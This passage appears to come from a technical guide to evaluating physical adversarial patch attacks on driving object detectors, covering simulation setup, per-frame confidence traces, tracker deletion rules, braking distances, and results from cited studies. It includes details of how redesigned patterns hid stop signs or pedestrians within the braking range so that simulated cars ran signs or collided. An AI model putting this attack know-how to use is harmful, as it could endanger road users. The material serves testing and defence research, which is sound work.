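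Camera height determines where the sign appears in the image and what is behind it. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and the sign's centre is at 2.5 metres, the centre appears 220 pixels above the middle of the image from 5 metres away. Raising the camera to 2.4 metres would reduce that to 20 pixels.

The simulated camera's resolution should match the real camera's, and the detector's own software should do any shrinking. The simulator should advance by a fixed time step for each image, which is exactly 0.05 seconds at 20 frames a second, the rate that *AD$^2$* (2026) used to record CARLA drives. If the simulator runs in real time, it may skip frames while the detector is busy, and a skipped frame looks like a sudden jump in distance. Fixing the exposure prevents a bright pattern from darkening the rest of the image, which would add a second difference between the attacked run and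 its control.

Next, the tester fixes the path and speed. The safest way is to drive the route once, save the camera's position and rotation at every time step, and replay the saved poses in every run. Frame 40 then shows the sign from the same point with and without the pattern. This works for an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test the car may brake in one run and not in another, so the frames no longer match.

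A smooth camera path leaves out the shaking of a real car. Pitching the camera by one degree moves objects near the middle of the image by about 17 pixels, which is the sign's entire width at 45 metres. The tool by Liu and colleagues can add random jitter or rotation to a camera. They show that a defence that removes the background erased the patch when the camera stood still but failed when the camera moved slightly.

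### Running the control and logging every frame

The first run uses the unaltered sign. If the detector doesn't find it reliably in the distance bands that matter, the tester should fix that before going further. The tester then replays the same poses with the adversarial pattern, the plain patch and the random texture, changing only the sign's texture.

Each frame needs its own record, because a video with boxes drawn on it leaves no way to recompute the results.

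| Record for each frame | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Frame number and simulated time | Keeps the order and exposes skipped frames |
| Position and rotation of camera and sign | Gives distance and angle; confirms that two runs match |
| True box around the sign | Decides which detected boxes count |
| Visible pixels of the sign and of the pattern | Separates a blocked view from a successful attack |
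| All boxes and scores, including those below the threshold | Allows rescoring at another threshold |
| Random seed, exposure and software versions | Allows someone else to repeat the run |

Simulators can supply the pixel count through a segmentation mask, an image that marks which object each pixel belongs to. A regular octagon $w$ pixels wide covers about $0.83w^2$ pixels, so the example sign should cover about 1,165 at 20 metres. If the mask contains only 600 sign pixels, something is hiding about half of the sign. The count should be the same with every texture. If it isn't, swapping textures has changed the sign's shape or position.

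The last step is to repeat everything with new random seeds, which determine details such as the traffic and pedestrians. Liu and colleagues' tool can reproduce a dataset from its configuration file and seed. All four versions of the sign should run with the same seed before the tester moves on to the next, so that the attack gain for each seed is measured under the same conditions. It is also worth running the control twice with one seed, since any difference between those two runs is noise from the software.

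Repeating each of the 72 runs planned earlier with ten seeds would make 720 runs and, at 73 frames each, about 53,000 images. The tester should also keep the test route separate from any scene used to compute the pattern. *AD$^2$* similarly trains its attack detector on one CARLA route and tests it on another.

### Faults that look like results

A fault in the simulation can make a pattern seem weaker or stronger than it is. With placeholders, the most common problem is that software misplaces the panel's corners, which it has to find in each frame. Phute and colleagues report that an error of a couple of pixels can drastically change how the pasted pattern looks. Two pixels correspond to 4 centimetres on the example sign at 20 metres, and to 9 centimetres at 45 metres. These errors make the pattern jump from frame to frame, which a printed sticker could not do.

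Phute and colleagues argue that this makes attacks look stronger than they are. It could also weaken a pattern that depends on precise alignment, so the error could go either way. To check for the fault, a tester can paste a chessboard in place of the pattern, warp each frame so that the sign faces the viewer, and play the result. If the squares move, the fault is present.

Missing shadows and missing occlusion are easier to spot. A pasted pattern stays bright when a tree shades the sign, and it covers a pedestrian who walks in front of the sign. In the log, the pattern's brightness stays constant while the pole's changes, or the pattern has more visible pixels than the mask allows.

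Wrong brightness encoding affects the whole image, so the dark pictures that Unreal saves on some Linux servers, described earlier, can be mistaken for an overcast day. To detect the error, the tester can place a grey card of known value beside the sign and check its pixel value on every machine before the first run.

A texture can also appear on the object in the wrong arrangement. Every 3D model has a layout that assigns each part of a flat texture to a part of the surface. Phute and colleagues tested published camouflages for an Audi that need different patterns on the left and right sides, but CARLA's model of the car mirrors one side onto the other. They had to replace the layout to test the camouflages as designed instead of a scrambled pattern. A texture with numbered squares makes such errors easy to see.

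Combining two renderers can mismatch their axes and units. *UNDREAM*'s conversion table gives Unreal's unit as the metre, while the later ALLUDE paper, by some of the same researchers, treats it as about a centimetre. Confusing the two would put a sign meant to be 45 metres away at 45 centimetres. The quickest check is to place an object of known width at a known distance and measure its width in pixels.

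The hardest fault to repair is a detector that barely recognises the simulator's objects. In Armory's published results for one set of 31 CARLA images, an undefended detector missed 19% of objects without an attack and 27% with one, so the attack added only 8 points. For a tracking test, Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* report a detection accuracy of 0.49 before any attack and 0.18 with an adversarial patch, where 1 is perfect. That drop is large, but a system that scores 0.49 without an attack poorly represents the one in a car.

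One remedy is to train the detector on simulator images. *CART* provides 4,500 labelled images from a moving car in CARLA's Town 10, by day and night and in rain and fog. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* did this with images supplied by Armory, and its detector then recognised only vehicles and pedestrians. But retraining changes the model being tested. To test a particular car's detector, it seems better to replace the simulator's sign with a more realistic one and exclude the distance ranges where the detector still misses it.

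### ALLUDE and the effect of a moving camera

ALLUDE, the system by Phute and colleagues cited earlier on weather, is the broadest attempt so far to include camera motion. It offers 10 objects, each in its own scene, with 9 weather settings, 5 camera paths, 3 detectors and 4 methods of computing a texture, for a total of 5,400 combinations. The researchers chose 100 of these by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over the options for each factor.

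Since the sample was balanced, each camera path had 20 combinations. Only one set of counts fits both the published percentages and the earlier totals of 40 successes in 86 usable combinations.

| Camera path | Frames | Usable combinations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, elevated, looking down | 48 | 9 of 20 | 7 | 78% |
| Tight orbit, about 5–10 m away | 96 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 65% |
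| Wide orbit, about 20–30 m away | 120 | 20 of 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Static, frontal | 48 | 17 of 20 | 7 | 41% |
| Flyover in a straight line, about 6–30 m | 120 | 20 of 20 | 4 | 20% |

Phute and colleagues conclude that attacks get harder as the camera's path becomes more complex. The flyover fits this, since its distance, angle and framing change at once. But the detector was harder to fool from the static frontal camera than from either orbit, so motion alone doesn't explain the order of difficulty.

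The 78% is also based on only nine combinations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%. In the other 11 of the 20 elevated combinations, the detector missed the unaltered object. It may have been close to missing the object in the remaining nine too, which would make the attack more likely to succeed.

The rule for excluding combinations also works differently for moving cameras. It removes a combination only if the benign mAP@50 is exactly zero, which will rarely happen with a moving camera because the detector can nearly always handle at least one view. Since any mAP@50 below 0.5 counts as a successful attack, a run that scored 0.45 without any attack could be counted as a success. Subtracting the benign score for each combination would avoid this.

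In a statistical model of the 86 results, the type of object accounted for 22% of the model's fit and the camera path for 10%. Neither the detector nor the method of computing the texture had a significant effect. The model has 26 predictors for 86 results, so these figures are rough. The attack hid the traffic light in all 8 usable combinations, the stop sign in 3 of 10 and the fire hydrant in none of 10.

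Even the flyover's 20% comes from textures computed for that path. The second study used fixed textures and compared the same five paths, again by mAP@50, using DETR, a simulated Audi and clear noon light.

| Camera path | Ordinary paint | Random texture | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, elevated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Static, frontal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
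| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tight orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

RAUCA and the ALLUDE texture hid the car completely from the static elevated camera but lost much of that effect once the camera moved. FCA was weaker from the moving cameras than from the static frontal one. CAMOU had no effect from either static camera, but its scores were lower on all three moving paths than from the static cameras.

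The random texture scored 0.64 on the flyover, a stronger effect than CAMOU, FCA or the ALLUDE texture had. On the tight orbit it matched or beat the same three. Only RAUCA did better than the random texture on every path, by 9 points on the flyover, 11 on the tight orbit and 46 on the wide one.

None of the five camera paths simulates driving towards the object. The flyover comes closest because the camera's distance from the car changes, but it views the car from above. To test a stop sign, a tester would replace the flyover with the saved camera poses of a roadside approach. RAUCA's score of 0.49 on the wide orbit could mean either that the detector misses the car from one whole side or that it misses the car intermittently all the way round.

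## Reading confidence scores frame by frame

An average over a whole drive discards the order of the frames, so RAUCA's 0.49 has two possible explanations. A confidence trace keeps that order by plotting the detector's score for the target in each frame. It shows whether the misses were scattered or clustered, and how far away the car was when they happened.

### Drawing the trace

The vertical axis runs from 0 to 1. The horizontal axis shows the distance to the sign, with the farthest point on the left so that the car's approach runs from left to right. A second scale along the top shows the time. The time marks are evenly spaced at constant speed, but they get closer together near the sign when the car brakes.

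The same axes should also show the benign trace and a horizontal line at the detection threshold. If a simulator replayed the same camera poses in both runs, the vertical gap between the traces is the pattern's effect at that point on the road. Physical recordings never line up this well, so the tester has to average each trace over short stretches, such as one metre, before comparing them. The individual points should stay visible, because averaging hides rapid changes.

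The benign trace also shows where in the video misses can be attributed to the pattern. If the detector doesn't find the ordinary sign until the car is 20 metres away, both traces begin with the same long run of misses, which the pattern didn't cause. It makes sense, then, to measure runs only from the point where the benign trace stays above the threshold.

### What a missing box means

A missing box means the software reported no score, which is different from a score of zero. If the software deletes boxes that score below 0.25, the sign may have scored 0.24 or 0.001.

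Suppose the detector returns a box with a score of 0.60 in five of ten frames and nothing in the other five. Averaging only the returned boxes gives 0.60, which ignores the missed frames. Counting the missing scores as zeros gives 0.30, which is probably too low. The true mean is between 0.30 and 0.425, the value if every missing score had been just under the 0.25 cutoff.

The vase experiment by Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero shows how misleading the average confidence of the returned boxes can be. With the vase 25 centimetres behind the clear sheet under the LED bulb and no patch, YOLOv2 found it in all 500 frames, with a mean confidence of 0.872. With one of the adversarial patches in front of the vase, YOLOv2 missed it in about 95% of frames, but the mean confidence of the 27 boxes that did find it was 0.870.

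The remedy is to record with the software's cutoff close to zero, for example at 0.001, and apply the real threshold afterwards. Some gaps will remain. The detector may have mislabelled the sign or misplaced the box, duplicate removal may have deleted the box, or a lorry may have blocked the view. Marking each cause with a different symbol along the bottom of the graph distinguishes them.

### Matching boxes to the sign

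With the cutoff near zero, the detector may return hundreds of boxes per frame, and the tester has to decide which one belongs to the sign. For their digital tests of patches on cars in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) took the highest-scoring box among those that sufficiently overlapped the car's reference box. For their videos, they tracked each car with an annotation tool, so they knew where it was even when the detector missed it. A simulator supplies this position automatically.

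Taking only one box per frame matters because a detector can box the same object twice. In one of Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's settings, YOLOv2 returned 955 vase boxes for 500 frames because it boxed the upper and lower parts of the vase separately in nearly all of them.

The overlap rule can also create false gaps when the sign is small. If a box is the right size but shifted sideways and upward by the same amount, its IoU with the true box falls below 0.5 once each shift exceeds about 18% of the sign's width. That limit is 3 pixels for a sign 17 pixels wide (45 metres away in the earlier worked example) and 34 pixels for one 188 pixels wide (4 metres away). A distant sign can therefore drop in and out of the trace while its score stays steady. Plotting the IoU under the confidence trace makes these gaps easy to recognise.

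### Why scores flicker near the threshold

Scores vary slightly from frame to frame even when nothing important changes. Sensor noise differs in every image, and resizing spreads the sign's edges across the pixels a little differently each time the car moves.

This variation matters most when the score is close to the threshold. Suppose the score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.03, independently in each frame, and the threshold is 0.25. If the mean score is 0.40, the detector almost never misses the sign. If the mean is 0.26, it misses the sign in about 37% of frames, and the score crosses the threshold about nine times in 20 frames. A pattern that lowers the mean from 0.40 to 0.26 causes this flicker, but so does anything else that lowers it as much, such as greater distance from the sign.

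YOLOv2 found Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's uncovered vase in 298 of 500 frames of a motionless scene, which may be a case of this, but the published counts don't show which frames it missed. Random noise is a likely cause if the 202 misses were scattered, but if they came in one block, something, such as the lamp, probably drifted during the recording.

A tester can separate flicker from larger changes by counting a crossing only when the score moves from below 0.20 to above 0.30, or back. The tester should also report the ordinary count, since the car's software may well use a single threshold.

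### Two traces with the same success rate

In this invented example, two traces have 40 frames each, recorded at 20 frames a second from a car driving at 25 miles per hour, and the threshold is 0.25. In the alternating trace, the score switches between 0.22 and 0.28 from one frame to the next. In the block trace, the score is 0.70 for the first ten frames, 0.05 for the next 20, and 0.70 for the last ten.

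Let $m_t$ equal 1 if the detector misses the sign in frame $t$ and 0 if it finds it. The number of threshold crossings over $n$ frames is then

$$C=\sum_{t=2}^{n}\left|m_t-m_{t-1}\right|,$$

and the longest run of misses is the largest number of consecutive frames with $m_t=1$.

| Measure | Alternating trace | Block trace |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Longest run of misses | 1 frame | 20 frames |
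| Duration of that run | 0.05 s | 1 s |
| Distance driven in that time | 0.56 m | 11.2 m |
| Threshold crossings | 39 | 2 |
| Mean score | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Success rate at a threshold of 0.20 | 0% | 50% |
| Success rate at a threshold of 0.30 | 100% | 50% |

The block trace has the higher mean score, but it also contains the gap more likely to affect a car. Its success rate is more reliable because it stays the same when the threshold moves slightly.

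If the detector had an independent 50% chance of missing each frame, a 40-frame trace would cross the threshold about 20 times, and its longest run of misses would typically be four or five frames. Both invented traces are far from these values, in opposite directions.

Testers should report runs in seconds and metres as well as frames, since 20 frames last one second at 20 frames a second and two seconds at 10. The frame rate can also change the success rate. If the tester keeps only every other frame of the alternating trace, the success rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on which frame comes first. The detector should therefore process frames at the rate the car uses.

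### Emergency lights that make scores swing

Scores can also rise and fall regularly even when nobody has computed a pattern. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a parked car with flashing emergency lights on its roof. The team came mainly from Ben-Gurion University, with others from Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine. Hope (2024), in *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*, reported on an earlier version of the work, which called the effect EpileptiCar.

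One 30-second recording from the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 had the lights off for the first half and flashing for the second. While the lights were off, the detectors' scores for the car stayed above 0.9. Once they were flashing, the scores of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD (an older one-stage detector) repeatedly rose and fell, with dips below 0.4. In one frame, the SSD score was 0.03.

To test whether the flashing set the rhythm of the confidence scores, Feldman and colleagues made a 60-second recording with a dashcam and a blue light. They applied a Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each frequency in a signal. With the light on, the scores of all four detectors had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second that was absent with the light off. A light sensor pointed at the same kind of lamp in the laboratory gave a peak at the same frequency.

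That match is good evidence that the lamp caused the swings. The dashcam recorded 24 frames a second, so one swing took about 18 frames. A car at 25 miles per hour would cover 8.6 metres in that time, and the 3.7-second approach in the earlier worked example would contain fewer than five flashes. The positions of the dips along the road would depend on when the car arrived, so a single approach could mislead readers about which distances are difficult.

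Confidence can swing regularly without causing many misses. Under a blue light, Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames, while under a red and blue light, about 20% of its scores were below 0.4. In a separate test with a phone camera five metres from the car, the lowest Faster R-CNN score was 0.59 in the dark and 0.95 in bright daylight. Longer exposures widened the swings, but changing the frame rate between 24 and 120 frames a second did not affect their size.

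The defence that Feldman and colleagues propose shows why the graph should include the threshold. It cleans up each image and passes it to a copy of the detector retrained on pictures with added flashes. On videos of real emergency vehicles, the retrained YOLOv3 scored an average of 0.71 on the cleaned images, compared with 0.50 for the original detector, and the share of scores above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%. But the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so at a threshold of 0.8 the retrained copy alone would miss the vehicle more often than the original. The full defence also runs the original detector on the unaltered image and combines the two sets of results to preserve every detection the original makes.

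The experiments followed 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, but they can't explain those crashes because Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors and used public ones instead. They report that three trackers failed to make up for the lost detections, but their graphs compare confidence scores and don't show how long a tracker would have kept the car in its record.

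In a test of a printed pattern, the benign control should reveal this kind of interference. If the unaltered sign's score rises and falls at the same rhythm, the pattern is not the cause.

### Why 400 frames can count as 21

Long runs and regular swings both mean that neighbouring frames resemble each other. At 25 miles per hour and 20 frames a second, a 0.75-metre sign at 30 metres grows by only half a pixel from one frame to the next. The background, the light and the camera settings also barely change. If the detector misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so the second miss adds little new evidence.

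The lag-one correlation measures this resemblance. It is the correlation between each frame's result and the result of the frame after it, with 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. If the correlation is $\rho$ for neighbouring frames and shrinks steadily with distance in time, as $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on, then $n$ frames carry about as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

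independent frames. With 400 frames and a correlation of 0.9, this effective sample size is $400\times 0.1/1.9$, or about 21.

The usual 95% interval around a success rate $p$ is $p\pm1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With a success rate of 50% and 400 independent frames, the interval extends about 5 percentage points either way. With an effective sample size of 21, it extends about 21 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

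Counting runs of consecutive hits or misses gives a number close to 21. With a success rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.9, the result changes from one frame to the next only 5% of the time, so the 400 frames contain about 20 runs, averaging 20 frames each.

Filming at a higher frame rate doesn't increase the effective sample size. If the camera records three times as many frames of the same drive, the tester has 1,200 frames, but the correlation between neighbouring frames rises from 0.9 to about 0.965, so the effective sample size is still 21.

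The formula is a rough guide because real approaches to a sign break its assumptions. The chance of a miss changes as the sign gets larger, and under a flashing light, frames half a cycle apart tend to have opposite results. The formula fails on the alternating trace, where a correlation near −1 makes the effective sample size approach infinity.

Resampling whole runs avoids these problems, because it keeps each approach intact:

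1. Compute the result, such as the success rate or the longest run of misses, for each approach.
2. Draw approaches at random from those recorded, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original set.
3. Average the results of the drawn approaches.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Suppose ten approaches of 73 frames each have miss rates of 20%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 50%, 50%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 80%. The mean is 50%. Treating all 730 frames as independent gives an interval of about 4 points either way, whereas resampling the ten approaches gives about 11. That is still somewhat too narrow, and the standard small-sample correction widens it to about 14.

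For the attack gain, the tester should resample each attacked run together with its benign control, so that both share the same seed or time of day. If all ten approaches were on one street, the interval covers only that street. To generalize to other streets, the tester has to film on several and resample the streets.

### The aerial recordings

Du and colleagues' study is an early example of plotting scores frame by frame in a physical test. They printed patches and placed them on car roofs or on the ground around the cars. They filmed the cars at 25 frames a second, from a drone 60 metres above a car park and from the tenth floor of a building beside a street. They ran every frame through YOLOv3, which they had retrained on aerial images.

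The car park plots show the objectness scores of three cars against the frame number, with and without the patches. The car park recordings contain 1,084 frames with patches and 1,042 without, or a little over 40 seconds of each. The side street has 4,699 frames with patches but only 526 without, so the baseline for every result there comes from 21 seconds of video. If neighbouring frames had a correlation of 0.9, those 526 frames would count as about 28 independent frames.

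The results are objectness ratios, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The recordings of moving cars include both sun and shade.

| Scene and car | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Roof patch, moving | Patch around the car, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
| Side street, white | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 |
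| Car park, grey | 0.509 | – | – | – |
| Car park, white | 0.746 | – | – | – |
| Car park, blue | – | 0.208 | – | – |

The attack on the grey car was weaker when the car moved. The white car's ratio while moving was almost the same as when it was parked in the sun, but higher than when it was parked in the shade. Among the parked cars on the side street, shade strengthened the attack only on the white one. The scene had a larger effect than motion or shade. With a roof patch in the sun, both cars scored much higher in the car park than on the side street, though the height also differed, and so did the patches, because Du and colleagues computed a separate one for each scene.

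They point out that the attack worked much better on the blue car than on the other two in the car park, even though its confidence score was already visibly lower without a patch. But the blue car was also the only one in the shade, so the recordings can't separate the effect of the car from that of the light.

The physical recordings also lack a random patch as a control. In the digital tests, a random patch on the roof reduced objectness by 29% on the side street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the computed patches. Some of the reduction in the physical scores may therefore be what any busy pattern on the roof would produce.

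Du and colleagues also calculated how the detection rate depends on the threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{NDR}_\tau=\frac{\text{share of frames with the patch that score at least }\tau}{\text{share of frames without it that score at least }\tau}.$$

Plotting this normalised detection rate across all thresholds lets readers look up the rate for the threshold their own system uses. But the rate ignores frame order, so two recordings with very different runs of missed detections can produce the same curve.

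The 2026 paper by Woo and Lee does not appear to be an independent confirmation of Du and colleagues' results. It tests the same kinds of patch on grey, white and blue cars in a car park and a side street. Its totals of 2,126 frames for the car park and 5,225 for the side street are exactly the sums of Du and colleagues' frames with and without patches. All eleven score ratios are also identical to three decimal places.

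Woo and Lee say they collected the data themselves, but the caption of their physical results table cites Du and colleagues, whose data was already public. In a conference abstract, *Evaluating Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detectors in Satellite Aerial Imegery*, Woo and Lee say they are reproducing one of the first physical attacks on car detection in aerial images. New recordings would be unlikely to match the old ones to the frame, so the physical results almost certainly come from the 2021 study.

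The digital results are close but not identical to the originals, so Woo and Lee probably repeated the digital part. For example, the roof patch reduced objectness by 72.6% on the side street, compared with 71.2% in the 2021 study. The physical ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 quoted earlier from their paper are best credited to Du and colleagues, and the two papers together report one physical experiment.

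## From missed frames to a lost object and a vehicle that does not brake

A confidence trace doesn't show whether a long run of misses affects a car. That depends on whether the tracker keeps the sign in the car's record throughout the gap, and on whether the car still has plenty of room to stop when the detector finds the sign again.

### How a tracker confirms and deletes an object

A tracker predicts where each object it is following should appear in the next frame, usually with a Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from noisy measurements. If a new detection box is close enough to the prediction, the tracker uses it to update its estimate for that object. Otherwise, the tracker moves the object along its predicted path and checks for a match in the next frame.

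Detectors miss real objects and report false ones, so trackers don't react to a single frame. Under a common rule, a tracker adds an object after $H$ detections in a row and deletes it after $R$ misses in a row. Wang and colleagues took three pairs of values for $H$ and $R$ from two open-source driving systems and a research paper. The last two columns assume 20 frames a second and a speed of 25 miles per hour.

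| Origin of the setting | $H$ | $R$ | Time without a detection before deletion | Distance driven in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 0.25 s | 2.8 m |
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0.3 s | 3.4 m |
| Research tracker (2018) | 4 | 40 | 2 s | 22 m |

Suppose a pattern hides the sign in 90% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The chance that the next six frames are all misses is $0.9^6$, or 53%, and for the next 40 frames it is $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%. The pattern would therefore often make a tracker with $R=6$ lose the sign, but would rarely affect one with $R=40$.

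A run of misses can start at any frame, so the chance of losing the sign at some point is higher than these figures. The next table covers one second of video, or 20 frames, and again assumes that misses are independent.

| Frames missed | Chance of 4 detections in a row | Chance of 6 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 12% |
| 70% | 10% | 54% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 97% |

At a miss rate of 90%, a tracker with $H=4$ would hardly ever confirm the sign. This matters most when $R$ is large, because a pattern that can't produce 40 misses in a row may still hide the sign if it prevents four detections in a row from the start of the approach.

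Real misses are correlated between neighbouring frames, so they cluster. If $p$ is the miss rate and $\rho$ the lag-one correlation, the chance that another miss follows a miss is $p+\rho(1-p)$. With $p=0.9$ and $\rho=0.9$ this is 99%, and the chance that the next 40 frames are all misses rises from 1.5% with independent frames to about 61%. A tester therefore can't tell from the success rate alone whether a tracker would lose the sign, even if they know $H$ and $R$. They have to run the tracker on the recorded frames in their original order.

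### The stretch of road where a miss still matters

A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{brake}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Wang and colleagues use two braking rates, 3.4 metres per second squared for safe braking and 6.0 for the hardest. If the car has to stop 4 metres before the sign, as in the earlier worked example, it must start braking at the distances below.

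| Speed | Stopping distance at 6.0 m/s² | Start braking at | Stopping distance at 3.4 m/s² | Start braking at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 14.4 m | 18.4 m | 22.4 m |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 19.0 m | 26.5 m | 30.5 m |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 24.4 m | 36.0 m | 40.0 m |

The critical range starts at the distance where the detector first finds the ordinary sign, because it would miss the sign from farther away anyway. The range ends where the car must brake. A pattern that hides the sign throughout this range makes the car start braking too late.

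Suppose the detector first finds the ordinary sign at 35 metres and the car can brake at 6.0 metres per second squared. At 35 miles per hour, the camera records about 14 frames before the car has to brake. At 25 miles per hour, it records about 37, so the detector has many more chances to find the sign. A pattern that makes a fast car run the sign may therefore fail against a slower car.

Wang and colleagues treat detections inside the braking distance as nearly irrelevant, because a car that first detects the sign there can't stop in time. That seems right for a car that hasn't started to brake. A car that is already braking needs 1.9 seconds, or about 37 frames, to stop from 25 miles per hour, and a tracker with $R=6$ could delete the sign during that time. Whether the car then releases the brake depends on whether its planner remembers the stop line. The RP2 pattern's only positive attack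 gains are in the last ten metres, so a tester shouldn't discard those frames without checking the planner.

### Feeding measured miss rates into a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested the whole chain from detector to brakes by driving a simulated car through a map of San Francisco in the SVL simulator, on a sunny day at noon. The simulator supplied the true position of the stop sign in every frame, and the software deleted that detection at random, at the attack's success rate for the car's current distance band. The team had measured these rates on phone video filmed along the driving direction, with the sign at the roadside.

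The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and standard controllers for speed and steering. The published summary shows no violations for any pairing of attack and detector in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The SIB pattern against YOLOv3 shows why. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. When the car was 15 to 20 metres from the attacked sign, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was already tracking it before the car reached its braking distance. The pattern's average success rate of 53.1% came mostly from frames recorded much farther away.

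When the researchers redesigned the patterns to work in the critical range, violations rose sharply. Each rate below comes from ten runs.

| Pattern and detector | Speed | Violations, original pattern | Violations, redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
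| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The often-quoted rise of about 70% is the average of the last column, a rise of about 70 percentage points from a baseline of zero. The 10% is a single violation in ten runs, which is hardly distinguishable from none, and it occurred only after a further change to the pattern. For both FTE patterns, the violation rate rises with speed, as the braking distances would suggest.

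The success rate over the whole approach predicted these outcomes poorly. An intermediate version of the RP2 pattern raised the success rate only from 71.2% to 74.2%, yet the car ran the sign in nine of ten runs instead of none. But between 15 and 20 metres, the miss rate rose from 65.4% to 99.3%. At 25 miles per hour the car has to brake at about 14 metres, so this version removed nearly every detection that could have made it stop in time.

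The same study also shows that published attacks can have serious effects without redesign. Wang and colleagues tested whether the car would hit a pedestrian wearing an existing adversarial T-shirt pattern. It hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, compared with 82% for a redesigned pattern. With YOLOv5 as the detector, the collision rate for the original pattern was 0% at 25 miles per hour, 10% at 30 and 60% at 35. The published table gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so how much the pattern raised the rate is unknown.

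### How far the zero violations can be trusted

Drawing the misses independently within each band probably makes the car look safer than it is. In the SIB example, the miss rate between 15 and 20 metres is 9.6%. With independent draws, the chance of missing six given frames in a row is less than one in a million. With a lag-one correlation of 0.9, it is about 6%. The recordings contained the real order of hits and misses, but the simulation used only the average for each band.

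Clustering also produces longer runs of detections, which help a tracker confirm the sign. Outcomes would then vary more from one approach to the next, with some cars detecting the sign early and others not at all. Replaying the recorded sequences, matched to the car's distance, would have tested this.

Combining the three speeds gives 30 runs for each pairing and lowers the upper limit on the true violation rate from about 26% to about 10%, but only if all three speeds are valid tests, which they may not be for some pairings. When testing the redesigned patterns, Wang and colleagues included only settings in which the car never ran the ordinary sign. This excluded RP2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour and FTE on YOLOv3 at 35, but their earlier summary lists zero violations with the ordinary sign at all three speeds.

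The stopping distance supports the omission, because the car needs 20.4 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour and YOLOv2 never detected the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres. Even at 25 miles per hour, a tracker with $H=4$ and 20 independent frames a second would confirm the ordinary sign before the last 10.4 metres in only about 60% of approaches. The main runs therefore probably used a more lenient rule or a higher frame rate.

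In a further test, Wang and colleagues confirmed that the settings matter by running the original FTE pattern on YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour with the three pairs of tracker values and both braking rates.

| Tracker setting | Violations, braking at 6.0 m/s² | Violations, braking at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| $H=3$, $R=5$ | 0% | 50% |
| $H=4$, $R=6$ | 0% | 20% |
| $H=4$, $R=40$ | 0% | 40% |

So an existing attack did coincide with violations once the car braked more gently. The difference between $R=6$ and $R=40$ is the opposite of what a longer tracker memory would be expected to produce, but it is two runs in ten and could easily be chance.

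It is harder to tell how many of these violations the pattern caused. A car that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared needs 36 metres to stop from this speed, and YOLOv5 never found the attacked sign beyond 35 metres. The car still stopped in time in at least half of the runs, so 3.4 can't have been a strict limit. A car with such weak braking would probably run the ordinary sign too, so settling the question required a benign control for each tracker and braking setting.

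The zeros depend on the simulated car, so the study's most reliable result is the comparison between patterns under the same settings. In that comparison, when the misses occur during the approach matters far more than how many there are.

### Cars that remember a sign until they pass it

Some production cars retain a detected sign for much longer than any of these trackers would. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested the sign displays of four cars. The cars came from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The paper calls the four cars C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both.

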